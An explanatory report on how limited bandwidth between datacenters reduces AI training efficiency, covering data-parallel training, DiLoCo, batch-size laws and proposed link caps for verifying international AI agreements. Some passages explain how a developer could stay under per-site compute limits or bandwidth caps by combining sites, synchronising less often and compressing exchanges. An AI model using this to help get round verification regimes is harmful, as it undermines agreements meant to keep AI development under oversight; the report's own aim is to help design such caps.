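# How much AI training efficiency is lost when bandwidth between datacenters is limited

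## Why several sites must exchange data, and the two ways a slow link costs

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips in two or more datacenters at the same time. Developers have usually kept each large run inside one building or campus, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training and a network inside a building is far faster than a link between cities. Some developers have begun to use several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several datacenters (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*), though the companies have not published how far apart those datacenters were.

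A *site* is one datacenter location whose chips share a fast internal network. *Inter-site bandwidth* is the data rate available between sites, in gigabits (Gbps), terabits (Tbps) or petabits (Pbps) per second, each unit a thousand times the one before. When inter-site bandwidth is too low for the training method, some of the chips' work is wasted. The amount wasted depends on the size of the model, the number of sites, and especially the training method.

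### What a training run does

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, using a large set of numbers called its *parameters* or weights. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Some papers report *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 28 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 28.

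Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the model's parameters. In each *step*, the chips run a *batch* of text through the model and compute the *gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. They then shift every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The *token budget* is the total number of tokens the run processes, which equals the batch size in tokens times the number of steps. Engineers measure the arithmetic in *FLOP* (floating-point operations) and hardware speed in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter that the token uses.

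The gradient has one entry for every parameter in the model, so sending it means moving a lot of data. The steps must run one after another, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Averaging the gradient over a bigger batch of text makes it more accurate, so training can take fewer steps, but beyond the *critical batch size* the extra text adds little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a design study for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, extrapolates from published experiments to a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens for a run that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That run would need about 1.8 million steps, each of which must take less than five seconds for the run to finish within 100 days.

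The simplest way to share this work between M sites is to put a full copy of the model, a *replica*, at each site and give each replica its own share of every batch. In *data-parallel training*, the replicas combine their gradients at every step and all apply the result, so they stay identical. In principle, this produces the same model as training at one site on the whole batch. Without the exchange, the developer would end up with M different models, each trained on a fraction of the tokens.

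### Reasons for more than one site, and caps on the links

The usual reason to spread a training run over several sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI searched for American gas plants with spare capacity, and the best it found could offer about 800 megawatts; its 10-gigawatt design needs 23 plants. It also reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling one training run between datacenters, notes a different obstacle for customers who rent their chips, which is that cloud providers often cannot supply a large block of GPUs (the processors used for AI) in a single region.

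Neighbours and legislators also make large datacenters harder to build. Observer's commentary *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In July, New York State imposed a one-year moratorium on new datacenters of 50 megawatts or more, as Hale (2026) reported in *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus, which is simpler to run, and to split a training run between sites only when they have no other way to get the power.

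An international agreement could force the same choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates the thresholds in eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Two would prohibit processing speeds above a fixed limit, 10^19 FLOP per second in one and 10^20 in the other. Those limits equal roughly 28 and 280 of Nvidia's current large server racks, in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI assumes for its hardware. If such a limit applied to each site separately, it would do little to stop a developer who could combine twenty permitted sites in one training run.

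This is the reason for proposing a *link cap*, a rule that limits bandwidth between sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a similar limit inside the datacenter. Groups of 128 chips would be connected to one another only by very slow links, so a large training run would take something like 100 times longer, but the same chips could still answer users' questions. Answering questions (*inference*) only requires moving text in and out. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, they estimate that each group would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second in training but receive only about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second in inference, about 1.5 million times less.

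Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, found the same kind of gap between training and inference traffic in a small hardware test. Across two machines with four GPUs in total, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 times less. A cap between sites would rely on the same kind of gap, but with far more chips behind each link.

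### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to arrive. Distance mostly affects latency, though people often blame it for the difficulty of multi-site training. When each site holds whole replicas of the model, latency is a far smaller problem than bandwidth.

Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal crosses 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. One full set of gradients for a 405-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, is 6.5 terabits. Sending it over a 10 Gbps link, which Epoch AI treats as a typical business internet connection, would take 648 seconds, or about 11 minutes. Doubling the bandwidth would save more than five minutes, while moving the two sites next to each other would save 5 milliseconds. The link would have to run at about 1.3 Pbps for the sending time to fall to 5 milliseconds.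 Switches along the way also add delay, but Epoch AI estimates it at around 28 microseconds each, which is negligible for a few dozen sites.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips within a site that hold a single replica must exchange intermediate results many times in each step. This normally requires latencies of a few microseconds and hundreds of gigabits per second between devices, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. A developer can split a replica across two sites by putting some of the model's layers at each, but then every exchange between those two groups of layers has to cross the long link. Replicas combine gradients only once per step, in bulk, so that exchange works much better over long distances.

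### Waiting for the link, or using it less

Suppose two sites train the 405-billion-parameter model over that 10 Gbps link, and each site can compute a step in 6.2 seconds, the pace Scher and Thiergart estimate for Meta's own run. If the replicas combine gradients at every step, the chips compute for 6.2 seconds and then wait 11 minutes for the link. Their *compute utilisation* (U), the share of running time they spend computing, is about 1%. The result is lost throughput, meaning that the final model is as good as it would have been on a fast link, but training takes about a hundred times longer.

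The developer can avoid most of the waiting by synchronising less often. Let each replica take H steps alone before the replicas combine; H is the *synchronisation interval*. If t is the time to compute a step and T the time to send one full set of changes, and if sending and computing never overlap, then

U = H·t / (H·t + T).

With t = 6.2 seconds and T = 648 seconds the formula gives:

| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Time computing | Time sending | U |
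|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 seconds | 11 minutes | 1% |
| 10 | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 9% |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 49% |
| 500 | 52 minutes | 11 minutes | 83% |
| 1,000 | 103 minutes | 11 minutes | 91% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume the link always runs at its full rate. They still show that the same 10 Gbps can be either far too slow or acceptable.

Long intervals between synchronisations reduce model quality, because the replicas diverge and combining them does not produce the model that synchronising at every step would have. The *quality penalty* is the resulting rise in loss after training on the same number of tokens. Researchers have kept it small with methods such as DiLoCo, in which a second optimizer applies the replicas' average change after every H steps, but whether it stays small for large models is much less clear. Scher and Thiergart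 reviewed the early experiments. With a model of about 150 million parameters, synchronising every 500 steps worked about as well as synchronising at every step. With 1.1 billion parameters, synchronising every 125 steps was slightly worse than the baseline, and every 500 steps was worse still. Even the larger model is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports both the added running time and the drop in model quality from one run, which trained a small language model across three supercomputers with different hardware and network connections. With H at 1,000, communication added only 6% to the running time. After 20,000 steps, though, the model's perplexity on held-out text was 34.7, against 28.2 for a baseline trained in one place, which is a rise in loss of about 0.21. Measuring only the chips' idle time would therefore have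 understated the lost efficiency. The system also allowed sites to drop out and return, which may explain part of the gap, and one run at a small scale is weak evidence about larger ones.

By comparison, Epoch AI's design aims for almost the same loss of time, at most 5%, but accepts no loss of quality. It calls for 6 Pbps between neighbouring sites to train a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, synchronising at every step. The two cases differ in model size as well as in method, so the ratio of their bandwidths would not be meaningful. But the design needs 6 Pbps because it gives up no quality to save bandwidth, and a developer who could not build such a network would accept some loss of quality instead.

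A rule-maker who sets a link cap therefore has to guess which method the developer will use. Scher and Thiergart's calculation shows how much the right cap depends on that guess. Ordinary data-parallel training needs 131 gigabytes per second, but they suppose that a determined developer could synchronise 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which reduces the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. To make even that run 100 times slower, they give an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, a millionth of the starting figure. They rightly call the adjustment rough, since the compression result comes from fine-tuning, the short extra training of a finished model, and nobody had shown that the two savings multiply at this scale. But if the savings are even partly real, a cap based on the starting figure alone would be far too loose. Kryś and colleagues estimate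 that infrequent synchronisation alone could reduce the requirement by up to about 500 times.

### What an answer would look like

Developers and regulators need a curve of useful compute against inter-site bandwidth, because no single bandwidth threshold for training can be right. The curve should let the developer choose the least wasteful method at each bandwidth. A workable definition of useful compute is the fraction of the run's compute that a single-site run would need to reach the same loss, so that both idle chips and a worse model lower it.

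Each curve holds for one model size and one number of sites. A model with ten times the parameters has ten times as much to send at each synchronisation, and adding sites puts more replicas out of step with one another. A chart may also combine a measured run with a billion parameters and a simulation with a trillion, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

Extra sites can become pointless while the curve is still above zero. In the table above, when two sites synchronise every 100 steps over a 10 Gbps link, each computes for 49% of the time, so together they process slightly fewer tokens than one site alone, even before any quality penalty. For that method, 10 Gbps is just under the *break-even bandwidth*, below which several sites together achieve no more than one.

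## The bandwidth needed when sites synchronise at every step

At a given batch size, a slow link only makes data-parallel training take longer. The slowdown depends on how long the sites take to compute a step and how long they then take to exchange gradients. Both times are easy to estimate, and model size has little effect on their ratio.

### One step, from local gradients to identical weights

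Each site gets a share of the batch proportional to its computing power, so all sites finish at about the same time. The chips run the text forward through the model's layers to make predictions, then work backward from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient. Each site then has a gradient that reflects only its own text.

The sites then add their gradients together, an operation called an *all-reduce*. If every site sent its gradient to every other, each site in a 23-site run would send 22 copies. In a *ring all-reduce*, each site sends fewer than two, however many sites take part. With four sites in a circle, for example, each site cuts its gradient into four equal chunks. Site 1 sends its first chunk to site 2, which adds its own first chunk and sends the sum to site 3, and so on. After three transfers, site 4 has the complete sum for that chunk, and three more transfers carry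 it to the other sites. The other chunks travel at the same time from different starting points. Each site sends six chunks in all, or one and a half copies of the gradient. With M sites, each sends 2(M−1)/M copies.

Every site then applies the same optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights) to the same total gradient, so the replicas stay identical.

Published bandwidth figures can differ by a factor of two depending on whether traffic goes round the ring in one direction or both. If it all goes one way, each link carries almost two copies of the gradient per step. Epoch AI counted this way in a 2024 study of the limits to AI scaling, and estimated that the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits each, would take about 5 seconds over a 51.2 Tbps connection. If half the traffic goes each way, as in Epoch AI's later 10-gigawatt design, each link carries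 at most one copy in each direction, and the same transfer would take 2.5 seconds.

The calculations below use the two-way convention. Bandwidth means the rate in one direction over one link between neighbouring sites, and each step is assumed to send one full copy of the gradient in that direction. This assumption is exact for two sites joined by a single link and overstates the traffic by under 5% for a ring of 23 sites. Each site in a ring sends to two neighbours, so a cap on its total outgoing traffic would have to be twice the per-link cap to permit the same run.

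### When sending keeps pace with computing

Let N be the number of parameters, b the bits sent per parameter, B the batch in tokens, and F the useful FLOP per second of all the sites together. With six FLOP per parameter per token, the time to compute a step is

t = 6·N·B / F.

Sending the gradient at bandwidth W takes

T = N·b / W.

The two times are equal when

W = F·b / (6·B).

This is the *matching bandwidth*. It does not depend on the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has ten times as much gradient to send, but each step takes ten times as long to compute, so the link has ten times as long to send it. Doubling the number of equal sites doubles F, which halves the time per step and doubles the matching bandwidth, unless the developer also doubles the batch.

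The cancellation is incomplete for a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Computing time depends on the active parameters, but a batch of tokens collectively uses all the parameters, so the sites must exchange the whole gradient. This raises the matching bandwidth by the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is about 7 for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters and 288 billion active, and Epoch AI assumes 18 in its design. A developer with limited bandwidth between sites could reduce the requirement by training a dense model, but would lose the compute savings that make mixture-of-experts models attractive.

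### Utilisation above and below the matching bandwidth

Suppose two sites train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 6.5 terabits of gradients, and each step takes 26 seconds to compute. Sending the gradients in the same 26 seconds would require about 250 Gbps of bandwidth.

The 26-second step time is an assumption, and the bandwidth needed depends heavily on it. At the 6.2 seconds that Scher and Thiergart estimated for Meta's own run, the requirement is about 1 Tbps. The same cluster could have either step time, depending on batch size. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's run used 4×10^25 FLOP over 72 days, or about 6.4×10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a 6.2-second step processes about 16 million tokens and a 26-second step about 69 million. A run with about a quarter of Meta's chips would also take roughly 26 seconds to process the smaller batch.

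If the chips stop while the gradients travel, a link with bandwidth R gives a compute utilisation of U = R/(R + W). If sending and computing overlap perfectly, U = R/W, up to a maximum of 100%. For the 405-billion-parameter model with a 26-second step, these formulas give:

| Inter-site bandwidth | Time to send | U without overlap | U with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tbps | 1.3 seconds | 95% | 100% |
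| 1 Tbps | 6.5 seconds | 80% | 100% |
| 250 Gbps | 26 seconds | 50% | 100% |
| 100 Gbps | 65 seconds | 29% | 40% |
| 25 Gbps | 4.3 minutes | 9% | 10% |
| 10 Gbps | 11 minutes | 4% | 4% |

Overlap doubles training speed at the matching bandwidth. At 10 Gbps it makes almost no difference, because communication takes up nearly the whole step either way. Without overlap, a developer needs about twenty times the matching bandwidth to lose no more than 5% of training speed.

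Real data-parallel runs fall between the two columns. The sites can start sending the last layer's gradient while the chips are still working backward through the earlier layers. But the first layer's gradient is ready last, and the next step needs that layer's new weights first, so some waiting always remains. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) simulated this waiting layer by layer. Data-parallel training needed roughly 100, 200 and 300 Gbps for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, and only a method that kept training during the exchange reached 100% utilisation. The requirement tripled while the model grew a hundredfold, which fits a formula in which model size has no direct effect. The simulation leaves out the networks inside the sites, so it probably overstates how well all the methods perform.

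### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's design is much larger, with about 51,000 Nvidia server racks spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States on a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The racks have a peak speed of 2×10^22 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes that 30% of this is useful. In 100 days they would do about 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known at the time. That is enough to train the 72-trillion-parameter model, with 4 trillion parameters active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes 4.8 seconds.

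For a dense model on this cluster, the matching bandwidth would be about 13 Tbps. The mixture-of-experts ratio of 18 raises it to 240 Tbps. Epoch AI also assumes, pessimistically, that sending and computing never overlap, and it limits the slowdown to 5%. That leaves about 240 milliseconds to synchronise, which requires 4.8 Pbps before allowing for latency. At the 6 Pbps Epoch AI chose, the gradients take about 190 milliseconds to send and the signal's trip round the ring adds 24 milliseconds, for a total slowdown just under 5%.

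A bandwidth of 6 Pbps is 25 times the matching bandwidth, and most of that margin goes toward avoiding the last few percent of lost time. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 Tbps, according to Epoch AI. If every link in the ring had that capacity, the chips would compute for about 45% of the time without overlap and up to 83% with it.

The hardware could handle the full 6 Pbps, since even the smallest site, at about 300 megawatts, would have network ports with a combined capacity of 44 Pbps. Epoch AI estimates that burying the fibre along highways would cost $290 million and optical switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the datacenters, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. The total excludes amplifiers along the route, which Epoch AI expects to add less than $5 million. Getting permits across many states looks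 harder than paying for the fibre.

Nobody has built such a network for training. The nearest precedent that Epoch AI cites is Nvidia's test with a 340-billion-parameter model at two datacenters 1,000 km apart. But the physics and prices are well known, so a well-funded developer could probably buy enough bandwidth if the links were not capped. The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation.

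### Why not take fewer, larger steps?

In the formula, the bandwidth needed is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so a batch ten times larger needs a tenth of the bandwidth. The critical batch size limits how far this can go, because beyond it a larger batch increases the total tokens needed for training and saves few steps.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the trade-off with a formula from earlier OpenAI research. Let D_min be the fewest tokens that can bring the model to a given loss, and S_min the fewest steps. Then a run with batch B needs

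D = D_min·(1 + B/B_crit) tokens and S = S_min·(1 + B_crit/B) steps.

At a tenth of the critical batch size, the run uses 10% more tokens than the minimum. At the critical batch size, it uses twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps. At ten times the critical batch size, it uses eleven times the minimum number of tokens, while the number of steps falls only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum. Increasing the batch size beyond the critical size therefore saves very little bandwidth for a large amount of extra computing.

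To find B_crit, Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models with between 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters, varying the batch size and the amount of data. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Another group reached the same conclusion in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). So a larger model trained on the same data cannot make efficient use of a larger batch than a smaller model can, and model size does not affect the matching bandwidth through B_crit either.

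Epoch AI used this law to get its figure of 1.1 billion tokens. The largest training set in the *Power Lines* experiments had 549 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's run would use about 3,600 times as many.

The 5% slowdown also doesn't include the extra tokens needed because of the design's large batch. The batch is at the critical size, where a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, the 2,000-trillion-token run would at best match a small-batch run on 1,000 trillion tokens. A single 10-gigawatt campus, with a much faster internal network, could use smaller batches and avoid much of this waste. If the formula holds at this scale, the 23 sites could lose far more than 5% relative to that campus, even though their replicas never diverge.

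### Smaller batches and the latency floor

The developer could shrink the batch and build faster links. The table below shows the trade-off for Epoch AI's model and 23 sites, with B_crit fixed at 1.1 billion tokens. The last column includes the 24 milliseconds of latency and assumes no overlap.

| Batch (tokens) | Extra tokens over the minimum | Computing time per step | Matching bandwidth | Bandwidth for a 5% slowdown |
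|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 100% | 4.8 seconds | 240 Tbps | 5.3 Pbps |
| 550 million | 50% | 2.4 seconds | 480 Tbps | 12 Pbps |
| 275 million | 25% | 1.2 seconds | 960 Tbps | 32 Pbps |
| 110 million | 10% | 0.48 seconds | 2.4 Pbps | impossible |

Halving the batch to 550 million tokens would cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by a quarter, but it would require 12 Pbps instead of 6. At Epoch AI's unit prices, the extra fibre and switches would cost about $150 million, far less than a quarter of the compute in a $240 billion cluster. Developers who are free to build would therefore have good reason to go well beyond 6 Pbps.

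In the bottom row, 5% of the step is 24 milliseconds, and the signal takes all of that time to travel round the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would help. DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If Epoch AI's cluster used batches of that size, each step would take about 0.27 seconds and latency alone would slow training by 9%.

Latency matters much less with large batches. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed an 11,000 km loop and two trips round it per step, which take 110 milliseconds in total. At that latency, a 300-day run could fit up to 240 million steps, over a hundred times the 1.8 million in the 10-gigawatt design.

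The delays add up quickly if the developer splits a single replica between sites with *tensor parallelism*, in which different chips multiply different parts of the same matrix. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes four exchanges per layer in each step, counting the forward and backward passes. A 120-layer model would need 480 exchanges per step, one after another, which would take at least 2.4 seconds over a 1,000 km link at 5 milliseconds each.

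### How large can the batch be?

Researchers disagree about the best batch size for very large runs, so the required bandwidth is uncertain too. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) points out that the formula in *Power Lines* implies that the most token-efficient batch is a single token, although in practice very small batches also give worse results. He fitted a different law, in which the loss has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, and compared it with three earlier laws for the best batch size. In all four, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data. But when extrapolated to 2,000 trillion tokens, they give values from about 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens, a 64-fold range. Schaipp's own law gives about 300 million.

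Schaipp also found that the largest batch that wastes at most 5% of compute is roughly four times the smallest, so a developer could probably use about twice the best batch size and waste little compute. On that estimate, a batch of 600 million tokens would waste 5%, whereas the formula in *Power Lines* implies more than 50%. Neither estimate is very reliable at this scale. His best-batch law predicts the loss poorly at the largest and smallest token budgets he tested, so he estimated the 5% range with a separate fit.

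The usable batch also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them brought the 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the mechanism behind the critical batch size no longer holds in current pre-training. It proposes a minimum and an optimal batch size instead, both of which grow as the loss falls. A run that starts with small batches needs more bandwidth, or loses more time, at the beginning than later. Epoch AI expects the effect on total training time to be small, because most of a run uses the largest batch.

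A better optimizer may raise the limit on batch size. Most of this evidence comes from AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested the newer Muon with batches that grew to 50 million and 75 million tokens. The models had either 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and 3 trillion training tokens, or 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) and 1 trillion training tokens. Muon's results kept improving as the batch grew, while AdamW's did not. For runs of those lengths, the *Power Lines* law gives critical batches of about 56 million and 34 million tokens respectively, so Muon was still improving at about the batch size where AdamW should start to waste tokens.

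Each doubling of the usable batch size halves the bandwidth needed between sites. If a regulator based a bandwidth cap on DeepSeek v3's batch of 63 million tokens, the cap would be about 17 times too high to slow a run that could use a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, even if that run synchronised at every step.

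## Synchronising once every many steps: DiLoCo and the choice of interval

Most recent research on less frequent synchronisation uses DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training) or a variant of it. The main choice is the synchronisation interval H, which trades bandwidth against model quality.

### One round of DiLoCo

Every site starts a round with the same weights, then takes H steps with AdamW on its own share of the data, using ordinary data-parallel training among its own chips. Nothing crosses the inter-site links during these steps. By the end, the M replicas have different weights because each has trained on different text.

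Each site then subtracts its new weights from its weights at the start of the round. The difference, called the *outer gradient*, has one entry per parameter, so it takes as long to send as an ordinary gradient, but it covers H steps of training instead of one. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce and pass the average to a second optimizer, the *outer optimizer*. This updates the weights from the start of the round, and all the sites begin the next round from the result.

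DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each round's movement over into later rounds. Let Δ be the average outer gradient, θ the weights at the start of the round, η the outer learning rate, μ the momentum and v a running total of past averages. The update is

v ← μ·v + Δ, then θ ← θ − η·(Δ + μ·v).

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish the first round with 0.90 and 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, and the average, Δ, is 0.07. Averaging the weights would give 0.93. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 the most reliable settings. With these, the first outer step is 1.33 times Δ, so the new weight is 0.907. If Δ stayed at 0.07 in every round, the outer step would eventually grow to seven times Δ. In practice Δ varies from round to round, which limits the build-up.

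Each replica keeps its own AdamW state, two running averages per parameter. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising these as well, which tripled the traffic without significant improvement. The outer optimizer also requires each site to store the starting weights and the momentum. Each site therefore stores five numbers per parameter instead of three, about 66% more, although it can move most of the extra data out of the chips' fast memory.

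### From federated averaging to DiLoCo

The idea of merging separately trained models is much older than large language models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1993 paper on parallel training of neural networks. In the simplest version, *local SGD*, each replica takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most basic optimizer, and then the replicas average their weights. McMahan and colleagues called the same procedure *federated averaging* when they used it in 2017 to train models on data that stays on people's phones. Other federated learning researchers later replaced the plain average with an outer optimizer.

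DiLoCo combines AdamW steps at each site with a Nesterov outer step, and all the sites take part in every round. It also synchronises much less often than most earlier work, which did so at least every 20 steps. A 2021 study of image recognition found that local SGD lost accuracy with 16 or more replicas even when they synchronised every 8 steps.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 500. They first trained one model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then copied it to all eight replicas and trained those for another 64,000 steps. The replicas received text on different subjects from one another, which should have made merging harder. The table compares DiLoCo with three runs that continued from the same starting model.

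| Run | Tokens processed | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, synchronised every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The times exclude any wait for the link. DiLoCo exchanged data 500 times less often than the large-batch run that synchronised at every step, and its loss was about 0.02 lower. But the researchers had tuned DiLoCo's outer optimizer, while the large-batch run kept settings meant for a batch an eighth of the size. The last row gives a better idea of the loss achievable with the same tokens. One replica that processed them in small batches reached a loss about 0.02 lower than DiLoCo's, but took eight times as long.

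The models were also tiny, at 60 to 400 million parameters, and the researchers trained them on unusually many tokens for their size. The DiLoCo run processed about 270 billion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter, compared with a common rule of thumb of 20. It showed that long intervals could work, but not how well they would work for a model a thousand times larger.

### How much bandwidth a longer interval saves

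Sending N parameters at b bits each over a link of bandwidth W takes N·b/W seconds. With a step time of t and no overlap, the earlier formula for utilisation becomes

U = H·t / (H·t + N·b/W).

For the 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, with t = 26 seconds and H = 100, each site computes for 2,600 seconds per round. Sending 6.5 terabits takes 65 seconds at 100 Gbps, 11 minutes at 10 Gbps and 1.8 hours at 1 Gbps. Utilisation is therefore about 98%, 80% and 29%. The table gives the results for other intervals.

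| Interval H | U at 100 Gbps | U at 10 Gbps | U at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 29% | 4% |
| 30 | 92% | 55% | 11% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% | 29% |
| 300 | 99% | 92% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

The same percentages repeat along the diagonals because U depends only on the product of H and W, so a tenfold longer interval exactly offsets a tenfold slower link.

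The results also depend on the step time. With the 6.2-second step that Scher and Thiergart estimated for Meta's run, 10 Gbps and H = 100 give 49% instead of 80%. In general, DiLoCo's matching bandwidth is the data-parallel figure divided by H:

W = F·b / (6·B·H),

with F the sites' combined useful speed and B the total batch, as before. Model size still cancels out for dense models. For the 405-billion-parameter example, H = 100 lowers the matching bandwidth from 250 Gbps to 2.5 Gbps, and 95% utilisation takes 47 Gbps.

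With H = 100, the same division lowers the bandwidth requirement of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design from 4.8 Pbps to about 48 Tbps for a 5% slowdown, which a single large submarine cable could carry. This is only arithmetic, since nobody has shown that DiLoCo works for a 72-trillion-parameter model at 23 sites.

At 95% utilisation, the link carries data only 5% of the time. In the 47 Gbps example, the average traffic is about 2.4 Gbps. To slow this run by the same amount, a cap on average daily traffic would therefore have to be about twenty times lower than a cap on the peak rate. Developers can fill the link's idle time by sending data while they compute, which the next section covers.

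### Comparison with simulated training

Charles and colleagues estimated these bandwidths with the simulator built for Streaming DiLoCo. For the 405-billion-parameter model with a 26-second step, the formula and the simulation give the following bandwidths in Gbps:

| Target U | Every step, formula | Every step, simulated | H = 100, formula | H = 100, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 249 | 127 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
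| 80% | 997 | 222 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2,240 | 268 | 22 | 16 |
| 95% | 4,740 | 324 | 47 | 34 |
| 99% | 24,700 | 324 | 247 | 127 |

The formula and the simulator agree fairly well for DiLoCo up to 95% utilisation, but they differ widely for data-parallel training. The formula assumes no overlap between sending and computing, while the simulator lets them overlap layer by layer. In data-parallel training, this overlap occurs at every step, so most of the sending adds no time. With perfect overlap, 95% utilisation would take only about 237 Gbps, much closer to the simulated 324 Gbps than to the formula's 4,740 Gbps.

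In DiLoCo, the same overlap happens only around the one step in every H at which the sites synchronise. It saves at most about one step's worth of sending time per round, which matters only when the utilisation target is very high. At H = 100 and 99% utilisation, subtracting one step of sending time in the formula lowers the required bandwidth from 247 to 124 Gbps, close to the simulated 127 Gbps.

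The remaining differences may come from rounding. The simulated bandwidths all fall on a scale where each value is about 21% above the last, so the researchers probably tested only those values. Douillard and colleagues had earlier used the simulator for a 10-billion-parameter model with the same step time and interval, and some of their results were one or two places higher on the scale. The simulated figures are therefore best read as correct to within 20% to 40%, even if the simulator is accurate.

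For 95% utilisation, Charles and colleagues' simulation gives these bandwidths in Gbps:

| Model | Step time | Every step | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 | H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 222 | 153 | 41 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 26 s | 324 | 184 | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek v3, 671 billion | 20 s | 687 | 391 | 127 | 72 | 28 |

For the 405-billion-parameter model, synchronising 100 times less often cuts the required bandwidth only about tenfold at 95% utilisation and about 63-fold at 50%. Data-parallel training can send data while it computes at every step, so it uses the link better than DiLoCo does. A regulator who divided the data-parallel bandwidth by the interval H would overestimate how much DiLoCo helps a developer who wants to keep nearly all the chips busy.

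DeepSeek v3 needs the most bandwidth because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with only about 35 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token. The step times for the two large models are generous. Douillard and colleagues use nearly the same times and describe them as the most charitable estimates they could make. If a model's step were four times shorter, every figure in its row would be about four times higher.

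### What a longer interval does to the loss

Replicas drift apart during a round because each one computes its gradients from different random text. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, derived how far this takes them. Consider one direction in the space of all the weights. Let s be the learning rate, σ² the variance of the gradient noise in that direction, and c the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward. After H steps, the variance of the gap between one replica and the average of all of them is approximately

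s²·σ²·(1 − 1/M)·(1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r^(2(H−1))), where r = 1 − s·c.

If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, r is close to 1 and the sum is close to H. The typical gap then grows with the square root of H, so a replica drifts ten times as far in 100 steps as in one. Where the loss curves more sharply, each step pulls the replica part of the way back, and the gap stops growing. But gradient noise tends to be stronger in those directions, so the replicas still differ most there.

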